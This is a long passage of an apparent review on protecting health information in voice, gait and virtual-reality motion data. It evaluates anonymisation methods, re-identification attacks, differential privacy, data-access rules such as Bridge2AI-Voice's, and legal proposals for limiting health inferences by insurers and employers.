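Researchers usually report an attacker's success at linking as an equal error rate. An attacker who accepts matches more readily misses fewer true matches but accepts more false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where these two error rates are the same. It is 0% for a perfect attacker and 50% for one who guesses. The health test can use the AUC.

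A protection that does well on one test may not do well on the other. Software that gave every caller the same actor's voice but kept their pauses would prevent linking but could still reveal dementia. Preventing linking does not help when the attacker already knows who is speaking, as an insurer does when it records its own members' calls.

Both tests need an attacker who adapts to the protection. A classifier trained on ordinary voices may fail on disguised ones only because they sound unfamiliar. A serious attacker would run the disguising software on labelled recordings, such as the public Parkinson's collections, and train a new classifier on the disguised versions. If the software raised the pitch of every voice by the same amount, the old classifier might make many mistakes, but the new one would learn to allow for the change.

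### How software replaces a voice

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of research competitions that began in 2020, provides the usual test for disguised speech. One of its 2024 reference systems, which the researchers behind *VoxGuard* also used, replaces a voice in four steps:

1. It measures the speaker's pitch from moment to moment.
2. A speech-recognition network converts the audio into a limited set of codes that represent the sounds of the words.
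3. The system picks an embedding that describes a different speaker's voice.
4. A network that generates audio combines the pitch, the codes and the new embedding into speech.

The altered voice sounds like someone else, but it keeps the rise and fall of the original speaker's pitch and should also keep their timing. Flat pitch and long pauses are among the signs of depression and Parkinson's disease. The 2024 systems also had to preserve emotion. In the SpeechDx benchmark, classifiers trained on acted emotion detected depression better than those trained on depression data, so a system that preserves emotion may also preserve some evidence of depression.

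The McAdams method is older and uses no neural network. It separates the vibration of the vocal folds from the resonances of the throat and mouth, then moves only the resonances. If $\phi$ is a resonance's frequency, expressed as an angle, the method replaces it with

$$\phi' = \phi^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and audio sampled 16,000 times a second, a resonance at 1,000 vibrations a second ($\phi = 0.39$) moves up to about 1,200, and one at 3,000 moves down to about 2,900. The speaker sounds as if their throat had a different shape, but the vocal fold vibration in the recording is unchanged, so a hoarse speaker should still sound hoarse.

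### Finding people in disguised speech

Guesses about a speaker's traits can help to identify someone whose voice is disguised. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) tested this with 72 celebrities, using gender, age group, accent and profession, but not health. The attacker in the study guessed these four traits from a single clip, then looked for a known speaker whose recordings had produced the same guesses.

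Before anonymisation, the attacker identified the right person 33% of the time. With each of four anonymisation methods, the success rate was between 18% and 29%. Picking one of the 72 people at random would succeed 1.4% of the time. The attacker had trained only on speech that was not anonymised, so one trained on anonymised speech might do better.

The researchers also compared the guesses with the speakers' true traits and reported a 42% success rate for one anonymisation system. That figure is hard to accept because success required all four guesses to be right, and the age guess alone was right only 36% of the time for that system. The calculation may have left out speakers whose guessed traits matched nobody.

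In *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?*, Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson point out that consistent mistakes about a speaker's traits can help an attacker to track that speaker. Guesses about health could be used in the same way. If software wrongly labelled a speaker as having Parkinson's in every recording, the label would still help to connect those recordings.

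VoxGuard tested attackers who retrained on anonymised speech and found that the equal error rate can hide a serious risk. With 30 reference clips per person, two retrained attackers had nearly the same equal error rate, 35% and 36%. At a threshold that accepted only one in 10,000 pairs of recordings from different people, one attacker still recognised 18.8% of same-person pairs and the other only 0.2%. The stronger attacker used the reference clip most similar to the disguised recording, while the weaker one averaged all 30.

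With 200 reference clips, the stronger attacker recognised more than half of true pairs at that setting. If it compared a disguised recording with 1,000 known people, including the speaker, it would find the speaker about 53% of the time and produce a false match about 10% of the time. Roughly 84% of its matches would therefore be right. A patient who has given many interviews or posted many videos is thus at more risk than one who has posted a single clip.

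The study also tested whether gender and accent could be recovered, but it did not test health. Comparing embeddings worked little better than guessing, while a small classifier trained on anonymised speech separated the groups almost perfectly. The replacement voices were chosen to have particular genders and accents, so part of this success may come from detecting traits of the replacement voice rather than traits that survived from the original speaker.

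### Speech disorders after anonymisation

*Addressing challenges in speaker anonymization to maintain utility while ensuring privacy* (Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2024) focused mainly on health in a study of 2,742 German speakers. It covered dysarthria, voice disorders (dysphonia), cleft lip and palate, and dysglossia, which is unclear speech caused by changes to the mouth or tongue, for example after cancer.

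Anonymisation made the speakers much harder to link, raising the equal error rate by up to 1,933%, to about 20 times its original value. Classifiers could still detect the disorders almost as well as before, and detected dysglossia slightly better. The researchers count this as a success because they want hospitals to be able to share useful recordings, but this anonymisation would not help someone who wants to hide a speech disorder.

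These results may overstate how much information about the disorders survived anonymisation. The adults with disorders were about 60 years old on average, while the healthy adults averaged 24. Patients were recorded at a hospital in Erlangen, and healthy speakers at more than 20 other places. A classifier could have separated the groups by age or background sound, and anonymisation may have preserved those differences too.

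A later listening test avoids this problem by comparing each speaker with themselves. In *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues, 2025), a voice doctor with 35 years' experience rated the severity of 180 speakers' disorders on a four-point scale, before and after anonymisation, without knowing which version was playing. For dysarthria, dysglossia and dysphonia, agreement between the two ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, and no rating changed by more than one point.

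The result is strong evidence that a disguised voice can still sound just as ill. But one doctor's ratings cannot show how every listener would react, and the researchers tested only the McAdams method. A neural system that discards more of the original sound might hide more of the disorder.

### Clinical recordings without names

Some clinical recordings cannot go through software that alters the voice, because it might change slight abnormalities that doctors need to hear. In an interview for *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, the founder of one voice-analysis company said, "I can't change the voice because… then it's not useful." In such cases, hospitals may remove only names and other identifying details from the file.

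Wiepert, Malin and colleagues, in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, tested how easily an attacker could identify the people in unlabelled recordings. They used unaltered recordings of 941 people from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. In each test, the attacker had labelled recordings of about 500 people and unlabelled recordings of 55. Only five people were in both groups.

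The attacker's success depended on what people had said. When the labelled and unlabelled recordings were both of spoken sentences, 66.5% of the attacker's matches were correct. When the labelled recordings were of sentences and the unlabelled ones were of held vowels, almost none were. When both were of held vowels, about five in seven were correct. A hospital that shared only vowel recordings would therefore be largely protected against an attacker with YouTube interviews, but not against one with labelled recordings of the same vowel exercise.

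The attacker's accuracy also depended on the size of the search. In a separate test with celebrity interviews, the attacker made about one false match for every 50 correct ones in 100,000 comparisons. In six million comparisons, false matches outnumbered correct ones by 1.4 to one. The number of correct matches hardly changed, because there were only five people to find, but each extra comparison could produce a false match. Wiepert and colleagues conclude that the risk "appears small" in practice.

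That conclusion applies to an attacker who collects voices from across the internet, hoping to identify anyone. It is less reassuring if the attacker is an employer with recordings of 200 staff. Checking them against a dataset of 163 patients would take only 32,600 comparisons, well within the range where most matches were right, provided that some of the staff were in the dataset. The attacker in the celebrity test still missed about three of the five people who were in the dataset. But a correct match would reveal any diagnosis listed in the dataset, with no need to infer it from the voice.

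A speech disorder can make someone easier to recognise by voice. *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* reports an equal error rate of 2.40% for people with dysphonia, compared with 3.12% for healthy speakers. It found no significant difference for dysarthria or dysglossia.

### Sending words or sound measurements

A phone could transcribe speech on the device and send only the text, which would remove the pitch, hoarseness and tremor. Software can still detect dementia and, less reliably, depression from the words, even if names are deleted from the transcript.

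Other systems send a few measurements of the sound. *FeatureSense* (Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues, 2025) describes one for devices that listen for events such as breaking glass. The device calculates simple features, such as loudness and how often the sound wave crosses zero, and sends only those to the company's server. Processing half a second of sound takes about 10 milliseconds, and the system recognised city noises with 97.1% accuracy.

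The researchers tested whether an attacker could infer age, gender and ethnicity from the features. They mention health as a risk but did not test whether an attacker could infer it. One of the system's intended uses is detecting coughs, and they argue that it would prevent cough-monitoring apps from profiling their users. The system may hide a user's age and gender, but a company that receives a record of every cough already has health information.

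To measure leakage, Chhaglani and colleagues divide an attacker's accuracy on protected sound, $A_i$, by the accuracy on raw sound, $A_i^{\text{raw}}$, and average the result over $N$ traits:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_i}{A_i^{\text{raw}}}.$$

Even perfect protection would not bring this score to zero. If an attacker could tell men from women with 90% accuracy from raw sound, but only 50% (by guessing) from protected sound, the score would be 50/90, or 0.56. The reported 60.6% reduction in leakage is therefore not the share of people protected.

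In their tests of earlier filters, Kirigami, which deletes stretches of speech, hid words best but revealed the most about the speaker's age, gender and accent at the setting they used. Another filter, PrivacyMic, keeps only sound below 300 vibrations a second. Most adults' speaking pitch is in that range, so the filter could still reveal that a voice is monotonous even though nobody could understand the words.

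### Removing a chosen trait

In principle, software could remove the condition itself. In one common method, developers train two networks against each other. One network, $T$, alters the speech, and the other, $A$, tries to guess the trait from the result:

$$\min_T \max_A \left[L_{\text{content}}(T) - \lambda L_{\text{guess}}(T,A)\right].$$

The term $L_{\text{content}}$ is large when the altered speech loses something useful, such as the words, and $L_{\text{guess}}$ is large when the guesser makes mistakes. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much usefulness the developers will give up for privacy.

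This method requires labelled recordings of every condition the developers want to hide. Software trained to remove signs of Parkinson's might leave signs of depression. Even if the software defeats one classifier, a newly trained one might still detect the condition. Some signs are also hard to separate from the words themselves. Imprecise consonants can be a sign of dysarthria, but correcting them requires deciding which word the speaker intended.

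### Disguising a walk

Blurring someone's face in a video leaves the hips, knees and ankles visible, so a classifier can still measure step timing, asymmetry and arm swing. Replacing the person with a moving skeleton hides clothing and skin but keeps the joint positions that many gait classifiers use. Silhouettes keep the outline of the body, which identification software also uses.

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GaitProtector*, tried to change the walk itself while preserving signs of scoliosis. Their software starts with a silhouette video and a model that can generate video. It converts the walk into the model's internal numbers, then adjusts them in 50 rounds. Each round makes the walk look less like its owner's and more like another person's, by reducing

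$$1.5\left[1-\cos(e_{\text{new}},e_{\text{target}})\right] + 0.1\cos(e_{\text{new}},e_{\text{owner}}).$$

Each $e$ is an embedding from gait-recognition software, and a higher cosine means the software rates two walks as more similar. The second person's walk serves as a realistic target for the changes. Without that target, the changes were more likely to distort the body.

On 120 test videos, average identification accuracy across three recognition systems fell from 87.2% to 20.0%, and accuracy on one of the systems fell from 89.6% to 15.0%. In a separate collection, a scoliosis classifier correctly classified 91.4% of the original walks and 74.2% of the altered ones. A simpler method that moved the edges of the silhouette reduced identification further, to 5.0%, but also lowered the scoliosis classifier's accuracy to 59.3%.

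None of these figures comes from an attacker trained on altered walks. Duan and colleagues' "adaptive attacker" only turns grey pixels black or white, which removes faint changes at the edges. Someone with the software could alter a large set of labelled walks and train a new classifier on them for identity, scoliosis or both. The fall in accuracy to 74.2% therefore does not show that a quarter of the health information has gone. Overall accuracy also does not show how many people with scoliosis the tested classifier still detected.

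The method is also slow. Altering 30 frames, about a second of ordinary video, took about three minutes on a powerful graphics processor. A hospital could use it on a dataset before publication, but it is too slow to protect live footage from a shop's cameras.

### Motion in virtual reality

Researchers have studied identification in virtual reality far more than health inference. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of motion data. Of the 62 papers on attacks, 49 concerned recognising people and only eight concerned health or bodily signals such as heart rate. Of the 50 on defences, 42 concerned recognising people and six concerned health or bodily signals.

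Many defences also faced weak tests. Researchers tested protections only against attackers who did not know about them in 26 of the 50 papers, only against attackers who did in 11, and against both in five. The number of people an attacker had to choose between ranged from four to 56,082, which makes the success rates difficult to compare. A 50% success rate is no better than chance with two people, but shows a serious weakness with thousands.

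*Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows how quickly a stronger attacker can make a defence inadequate. A new network identified 500 Beat Saber players from 30-second recordings with 98% accuracy. It was still right 84% of the time when given only one number per frame, describing the rotation of the left hand. An earlier defence had added random noise to players' apparent height and arm span but had not altered hand rotation. The network had more than three hours of training data per player, far more than most attackers would have in 2023.

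Nair and colleagues then built their own defence. They trained one network to recognise what a player was doing and another to recognise who was playing. They used both to train a third network that changes who appears to be playing while keeping the action. A player gets a new false identity for each session.

The researchers argue that software that hides identity must, in practice, also hide personal traits connected with it. The studies of disordered speech are evidence against applying this argument to health. Millions of people have Parkinson's, so a recording could reveal the disease without identifying the person. The researchers also say that nobody could connect an inferred trait with an anonymous player. That is true only if nothing else identifies the player, and a game company usually has an account name and a payment record.

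### Protections that leave the recording unchanged

Other methods control who can use a recording or what someone can learn from a trained model. They do not depend on an AI model following a privacy instruction, but each stops only certain attackers.

| Protection | Whom it can stop | Who could still infer a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | A remote company that would otherwise receive the recording, and anyone who breaks into its servers | Whoever controls the device or receives its results |
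| Encryption during sending and storage | A thief or eavesdropper without the key | The company with the key and anyone it lets in |
| Federated learning | A central organiser who would otherwise collect everyone's recordings | Each local holder of recordings, and anyone who uses the finished model on someone new |
| Differential privacy during training | Someone trying to learn about a participant from the finished model | Anyone with the original recordings, or who uses the model on someone new |

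On-device processing works well if the device sends only what the user wants to send. A smart speaker that recognises "turn on the lights" and sends only that command reveals little. A phone that calculates a depression score and sends it to an insurer keeps the recording private but still discloses information about the user's mental health. FeatureSense has a related limit, because it assumes that users can trust the device and its operating system.

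The protection encryption provides also depends on who has the key. *Digital speech‐based markers to advance prognosis in Alzheimer's disease* describes a research collection that will contain about 4,000 hours of speech, encrypted during upload and in storage. Approved researchers will still need to link the speech to diagnoses and blood tests, because that is the project's purpose. More advanced encryption can let a server analyse speech without decrypting it, but anyone who can decrypt the result still learns the speaker's score.

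In federated learning, each hospital or phone trains a model on its own recordings and sends only the model updates to a central server, which combines them. The recordings stay where they are, but the updates can sometimes reveal information about them.

Differential privacy adds random noise so that no single person has much effect on the result. For two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one person, and any set of possible results $S$, a training method $M$ must satisfy

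$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a colleague's voice was in a dementia study. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the finished model could raise that estimate to at most about 2.7%. The guarantee covers only people in the training data, so the model could still detect dementia very accurately in other colleagues whose voices are analysed later.

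Hiding one person's contribution is also harder in a small dataset. A dataset of 30 patients needs far more noise, relative to the signal, than one of 30,000. ICT Health's *Privacy rethink needed for AI using speech in healthcare* (2026) describes a proposal to combine altered speech, differential privacy and federated learning. The researchers warn that people with rare diseases and speakers of less common languages may face a higher risk of identification or receive less accurate diagnoses. A hospital that reported only average results could miss these problems.

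Ibragimov and colleagues also consider attackers who control the virtual reality headset. Software cannot reliably stop these attackers because they receive the movement data first. Reliable protection requires a change before the sensors record anything, such as wearing different shoes or deliberately moving differently. Three of the 50 defence papers tested this kind of protection.

### The cost to disabled users

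Deliberately changing how one moves is tiring for anyone and could be dangerous for someone with poor balance. Few researchers ask users about such problems. Of the 30 virtual-reality defences that affect people while they use the equipment, only ten had a user study.

Anonymised speech also sounds worse. In the 2025 German study, ten listeners rated the quality of the original recordings at 79 out of 100 on average, and the anonymised ones at 49. Ratings fell by 34 points for people with dysarthria and 36 for healthy adults. People with cleft lip and palate had the lowest rating after anonymisation, 43. These ratings do not measure how many words listeners could understand, but the same loss of quality can matter more for speakers whom people already ask to repeat things.

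The listeners could also pick out the anonymised recording from a pair 91% of the time. Someone who used anonymisation software on work calls would probably have to explain why, and the explanation might reveal the condition they were trying to hide.

Systems that rely on speech recognition could cause a more serious problem. Such software makes many mistakes with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, as the ACLU noted in its complaint about Intuit. If a voice-replacement system makes similar mistakes, it could replace a correct but unclear word with a clearly spoken wrong one, and the listener would have no reason to ask the speaker to repeat it.

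A filter that makes speech sound typical may suit someone who is ordering a taxi and does not want to discuss a disability. It would be harmful on a call to a speech therapist, who needs to hear the disorder. It could also make a colleague less patient with a speaker who sounds fluent but still needs extra time to find words. Users would need an easy way to switch the filter off for particular calls.

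Some assistive tools need the data that a privacy filter would remove. Software that enlarges the cursor for people with tremor has to measure the tremor, and a fall detector has to detect an unsteady walk. If a filter smoothed the movement first, the cursor might stay small and the alarm might not sound. It would be better for the assistive tool to use the original data on the device and for websites to receive only a filtered version. This protects the user from the websites, but not from the tool's developer if the developer collects the original data to improve the product.

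## Proposed legal and institutional remedies

Lawyers and researchers have proposed several ways to limit health inference beyond what current law requires. Three hypothetical cases help to compare them. A life insurer secretly scores its recorded calls and correctly flags a customer as depressed. An employer's software wrongly flags a healthy job applicant as having Parkinson's disease. Another applicant, who has dysarthria, is turned down for a job because software gave their recorded interview a low communication score, without inferring any condition.

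### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) argued that European data protection law gives people some control over the data a company collects about them but little over what the company infers from it. Their proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and those that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using such inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inferences, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and how reliable the data and methods are.

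Whether an inference is acceptable matters most to a customer whom the insurer has correctly scored as depressed, because a rule about accuracy alone would not help them. The insurer would have to justify looking for signs of depression in a call about a policy. It would probably argue that depression predicts claims. Wachter and Mittelstadt say companies should not settle such questions alone, but the standards for settling them do not exist yet.

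Germany once had a narrower rule of this kind. From 2010, companies that calculated credit scores had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and could not base a score on someone's address alone. But credit scores are easier to check than inferences about health, because a borrower eventually repays or defaults, whereas an insurer may never learn whether a customer was depressed.

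People could also contest an inference by offering more information, but the organisation would not have to accept it. A healthy job applicant could send a neurologist's letter and still be rejected. Companies would also object that explaining their models exposes trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt treat this as a serious obstacle and suggest a company could justify its model to a regulator instead of to the people it scores.

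In rulings since 2018, the EU's highest court has extended the protection of health data to health facts that someone could deduce from other data. These rulings make it harder to produce a health score lawfully, but they do not require the tests of relevance and reliability that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026), a proposal from India, would require a "Validity Case" in which an institution states exactly what it claims about people, gives its evidence and lists the uses that the evidence supports. Independent reviewers would check it. If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to gather more, narrow the use, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions.

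This would help the applicant with dysarthria, because the employer would have to show that its score measures communication. Mukundan and colleagues explain why a good record of prediction would not be enough. Let $o$ be everything the employer observes, such as scores and managers' later ratings, and let $z$ be something it cannot observe, such as an applicant's ability to communicate. Then

$$p_q(o,z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o),$$

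where $q$ is an assumption about how the hidden quality relates to the observations. Many different assumptions fit the same observations equally well. A low score might mean that the applicant explains things badly or that the software misheard them, and a million more scores of the same kind would not show which. A human transcript of the interview might.

Mukundan and colleagues add that people should be able to get a review without first proving an unknowable "true" trait. However, the burden of this paperwork would fall on companies that follow the rules, because a manager who secretly runs a downloaded model on job interviews will not write a Validity Case.

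### Treating every inference as personal data

If every inference about an identifiable person counts as personal data, people can ask to see it and to have it corrected or deleted. A communication score would be covered as fully as a Parkinson's flag, since nobody would need to decide whether it concerned health. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the law in both the EU and India already works this way. India's law also requires data to be accurate if they are likely to affect a decision about someone, wherever the data came from.

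Neither law specifies how to show that an inference is inaccurate. The healthy applicant could offer a medical examination as evidence, but there is no "correct" communication score that the applicant with dysarthria could cite. Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because people's rights over them are weaker and often must be balanced against the company's interests.

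People also need to know who holds inferences about their health, because someone put on a data broker's list by mistake may never have heard of the broker. *Ensuring appropriate use of health data* (2014) reports that journalists have found mix-ups on brokers' lists of people interested in diabetes or living with multiple sclerosis, and proposes a right to review, correct and annotate such entries.

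A definition of personal data based on identity also leaves out inferences about people who are never identified. Wachter and Mittelstadt describe a shopping trolley that suggests products based on its contents and how fast the shopper pushes it. The shop does not need to know who the shopper is, so it could show different offers to someone who walks slowly because of arthritis, and that person would have no personal data to ask about. Some scholars would therefore abandon the distinction between personal and other data. Wachter and Mittelstadt consider that unnecessary and would regulate the inference or decision, whatever data it came from.

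### Regulating harm instead of types of data

In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) calls special protection for sensitive data a "dead end". Ordinary data reveal sensitive facts so easily that the protected categories could expand to include nearly all personal data, and most organisations would then be breaking the law. Solove would instead make protection proportionate to the harm and risk of each use.

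In an experiment reported in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), an AI system called PRIVA-SEE drew inferences from data on participants' phones. Of these inferences, 8.5% concerned medical conditions and another 2.6% concerned mental health conditions. The system inferred diagnoses, medications and doctors' names, sometimes wrongly. About 30% of its inferences were not about the phone's user, so a rule that depended on the user's consent would not protect other people.

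Solove's approach best suits the applicant with dysarthria, because being denied a job is a harm whether or not the score counts as health data. It is less certain to help the depressed customer. A higher premium is an obvious harm, but if the insurer's staff only read the score, the insurer could say that it did no harm. Counting risk as well as harm would help, though a regulator would then have to predict what the insurer might do. If unauthorised health scores were banned, the regulator could act as soon as it found one.

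Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reject the idea that AI can infer everything from everything in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*. They argue that many impressive results come from fitting a complex idea, such as political orientation or mental health, to whatever data are easy to collect. They contrast this with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and was trained on structures that biologists had carefully recorded since 1971.

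The mixed results for detecting depression from voice partly support those who doubt that such inferences are reliable. Unreliable inferences are still a reason for regulation, because an employer can act on an inaccurate score.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum also want to look beyond data types. They favour contextual integrity, a theory that also considers who shares the information, who receives it and why. It may be fine for a patient to share a Parkinson's flag with a neurologist, but not for an employer to have it on file. This approach seems more practical than a law based purely on harm, because a regulator can see who holds the flag before anyone has lost a job.

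### Asking again before a health analysis

Another proposal would require organisations to get separate consent before analysing existing recordings for signs of illness. *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* recommends written, opt-in consent, a plain explanation that voice data can identify people, and a way to withdraw. At least one company in the study already did this, so it is commercially feasible. Such a rule would have let some Highmark members refuse a depression score while others accepted one.

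Consent does little to protect the job applicants. The healthy applicant may agree because refusing could mean losing the job, and the software can still be wrong. The employer would not ask the applicant with dysarthria for consent, because it does not regard a communication score as health analysis. Surveys suggest that few people know what their voices can reveal.

Requiring everyone's consent can also hinder research. Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, warn that some groups consent less often than others, so a dataset of only those who consented may represent the population badly. People in old recordings may have moved or died. A law could allow research on such recordings under ethics review, but require fresh consent before anyone produces a score for a named person.

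### Banning some uses altogether

In *Redescribing Health Privacy*, Pasquale (2017) treats bans on particular uses of data as a key part of fair data practices, beyond notice and consent. The US law that keeps employers from obtaining genetic information is one model, because it does not rely on applicants to refuse a test or understand its error rate. A similar law could stop employers from obtaining or producing health inferences from recordings.

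A direct copy of the genetic law would not protect the depressed customer, because that law does not cover life insurance. If legislators extended the ban on secret inference to life insurers, the insurers could still ask about health openly, and customers could see the questions and correct mistakes. Insurers would object that people who know they are ill could buy more cover, which would raise prices for everyone else, but the ban would remove only the information that insurers obtained without asking.

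Employers who say that some jobs, such as driving a bus, require good health could use an open medical examination after a job offer, as US law already allows. Disability benefits agencies have to assess health, and a total ban could stop a claimant from submitting a month of watch data to show how much their walking varies. A narrower ban could cover only secret analysis and still let claimants submit their own recordings.

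The definition of a banned inference also matters. *Informed Consent* (2025) and *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) discuss the EU directive that the GDPR replaced. Both suggest banning the use of health data for targeted advertising, even with consent. Both also raise the question of whether such a ban would cover daily visits to a website of gluten-free recipes. A ban on producing a depression score is easier to apply than a ban on using any data that might reveal depression.

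The ban would protect the healthy applicant only if it covered false inferences as well as correct ones. It would not help the applicant with dysarthria, who needs a different way to be interviewed and a rule against tests that unfairly screen out disabled people.

| Proposal | Customer correctly flagged as depressed | Applicant wrongly flagged for Parkinson's | Applicant with dysarthria and a low communication score |
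|---|---|---|---|
| Right to reasonable inferences | Helps if regulators find the inference unacceptable as well as accurate | Allows a challenge, but the employer can keep its decision | Helps if the employer must show what the score measures |
| Every inference as personal data | Lets the customer ask for the score | Allows correction, but with no set way to prove the error | Lets the applicant see the score, but hardly dispute it |
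| Rules based on harm and risk | Helps if harm is likely | Helps | Helps |
| Separate consent | Helps if the insurer asks | Fails if the applicant feels obliged to agree | Fails |
| Ban modelled on genetic law | Fails unless extended to life insurance | Helps if it covers false inferences | Fails |

Even where a proposal helps, somebody has to discover that the scoring took place.

### The medical case against broad bans

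Doctors have good reasons to want voice and gait data. Recording a voice is cheap and easy, so it suits remote monitoring and places with few health services, according to *Interactive Panel Summaries of the 2024 Voice AI Symposium*. A patient who lives hours from a specialist could send a recording each week, and a change in their voice might prompt an earlier appointment. Many people with Parkinson's also welcome continuous monitoring of their walking.

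A law against inferring health from voice or movement would end such uses. A law restricting all data that could reveal health would go further, since the PRIVA-SEE experiment suggests that such data could include much of what is on a phone. Strict limits on sharing would also keep datasets small, which is a major reason published accuracy figures are unreliable. People with rare conditions would probably suffer most, because no single hospital has many of their recordings.

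These are strong arguments against banning the technology, but they do not justify letting an insurer or employer use it secretly. *Listening to the Mind*, a review of vocal biomarkers, recommends that software report its uncertainty, flag only "elevated risk" and send people to a human for confirmation. It cites a study of stress in which the software was right 70% of the time. A clinic can catch the other 30% by telling patients about a flag and ordering further tests, but an employer that scores applicants secretly has no such check.

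Clinical and commercial uses are harder to separate when one organisation both treats and insures people, as Highmark does, or when an employer's wellness programme offers mental health screening. A rule could therefore restrict who sees a score within any type of organisation, so that a care team could see it but the pricing department or a manager could not. A life insurer that requests someone's medical record could still see a false flag in it. Legislators could stop insurers from using any flag that a clinician has not confirmed.

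### Who can use the Bridge2AI-Voice data

Researchers can also limit misuse by controlling access to clinical recordings. Bridge2AI-Voice, which the US National Institutes of Health funds, is one example. *Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) describes version 4.0.0, which covers 48,226 recordings of 1,370 adults at five sites in the United States and Canada.

| Material | Who can get it | Why |
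|---|---|---|
| Description of the dataset and the code that prepared it | Anyone | Needed to understand and check the data |
| Sound measurements, diagnoses, questionnaires and transcripts of set tasks | Approved users who sign an agreement | The project considers them low risk |
| Medication and substance-use details | Users of a separate controlled release | Probably because they are more sensitive |
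| Detailed sound measurements and transcripts of free speech | Nobody yet | They capture what people said and need further review |
| Original audio | Users with institutional sign-off, through an access committee | It contains the person's actual voice |
| Speaker embeddings | Nobody | They are highly identifying |

The project also removes dates and detailed locations. To make speakers harder to identify, it deletes every second time step from some sound measurements, including spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. This may offer only limited protection, because each remaining spectrogram step covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 20, so together they still cover the whole recording. Someone with known recordings of a participant could probably still look for a match.

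The *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement*, written for version 2.0.1 of the Bridge2AI-Voice data, allows commercial research but forbids users to identify participants or share the data with outsiders without authorisation. Users also may not use the data in ways likely to harm or stigmatise participants, their communities or "members of specific populations". A vendor that trained a tool to reject applicants with Parkinson's would seem to breach this term. However, the agreement does not clearly state whether a trained model counts as data, so it may be hard to control what the vendor does with the model.

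The rules for children's data are stricter. Even the sound measurements are available only for non-commercial research, according to Bridge2AI-Voice's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Pediatric Cohort is via Synapse* (2026).

Clayton and colleagues, who include researchers from the Bridge2AI programme, question whether anyone can enforce such agreements. Repositories often lack the staff and legal powers to monitor users, and suspending someone's access is unlikely to deter misuse. Two other projects in the programme have tighter controls. One, on critical illness, requires researchers to analyse records in its own cloud system and blocks downloads. The other, on diabetes, watermarks downloads and requires a further application for research on anything other than diabetes. These controls make research slower and more expensive, and a model trained in a secure system may still contain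 traces of the data when it is taken out.

Withdrawing data is also difficult once people have downloaded copies. Nineteen participants from the previous version are missing from version 4.0.0, some possibly because their consent or eligibility changed. The earlier agreement requires users to destroy data on request, but the project would have to trust them to comply.

### Independent audits

An audit could examine both the recordings and the finished software. *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* recommends that companies document the microphone, the recording environment, the speaking task and how clinicians assigned each diagnosis. An auditor with those details could have spotted the risk that classifiers would detect dysarthria from background noise. The study also suggests ways for outsiders to verify a company's claims without full access to its data.

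It also recommends independent ethics review whenever a company collects human voice data, even if no university is involved. The rule would need to cover reuse as well as collection, because Highmark had already recorded its calls for another purpose.

Audits could especially help the applicant with dysarthria. An auditor could have people with and without dysarthria give the same interview answers, then compare their scores. This would reveal a disadvantage even if the software never identified a condition. But the insurer could secretly use a depression model that had passed an accuracy audit, so auditors would also have to check where the scores go. They also cannot audit software they do not know about. The Hungarian authority discovered Budapest Bank's emotion analysis only during another procedure, which supports letting regulators inspect call-centre software without waiting for a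 complaint.

### Disabled people's role in deciding what is acceptable

Clayton and colleagues write that patients and research participants have had little say in how institutions govern research data, and that those with the most power, such as funders and investigators, usually make the decisions. The Bridge2AI projects have sought the public's views through surveys, focus groups and panels. Clayton and colleagues suggest studying whether participants should also sit on the bodies that oversee data. By law, only federal employees can govern repositories inside US federal agencies, which limits this option there.

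Disabled people could have a vote on access committees and help decide which uses an audit should reject. Their priorities may differ from designers', as the interviews about tremor data suggested. Article 4 of the UN disability convention requires governments to consult disabled people's organisations on laws and policies that affect them, but a company choosing interview software has no such duty.

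A small committee cannot represent everyone. A person with Parkinson's who wants constant monitoring and a deaf employee who wants a human captioner need different things from the same technology. Indigenous nations have asserted collective control over data about their members, but disabled people have no single government to do this. Committees could instead bring in people with the condition a proposed tool would detect. They could also accept anonymous evidence, because someone who hides epilepsy or depression at work is unlikely to join a public panel about it.
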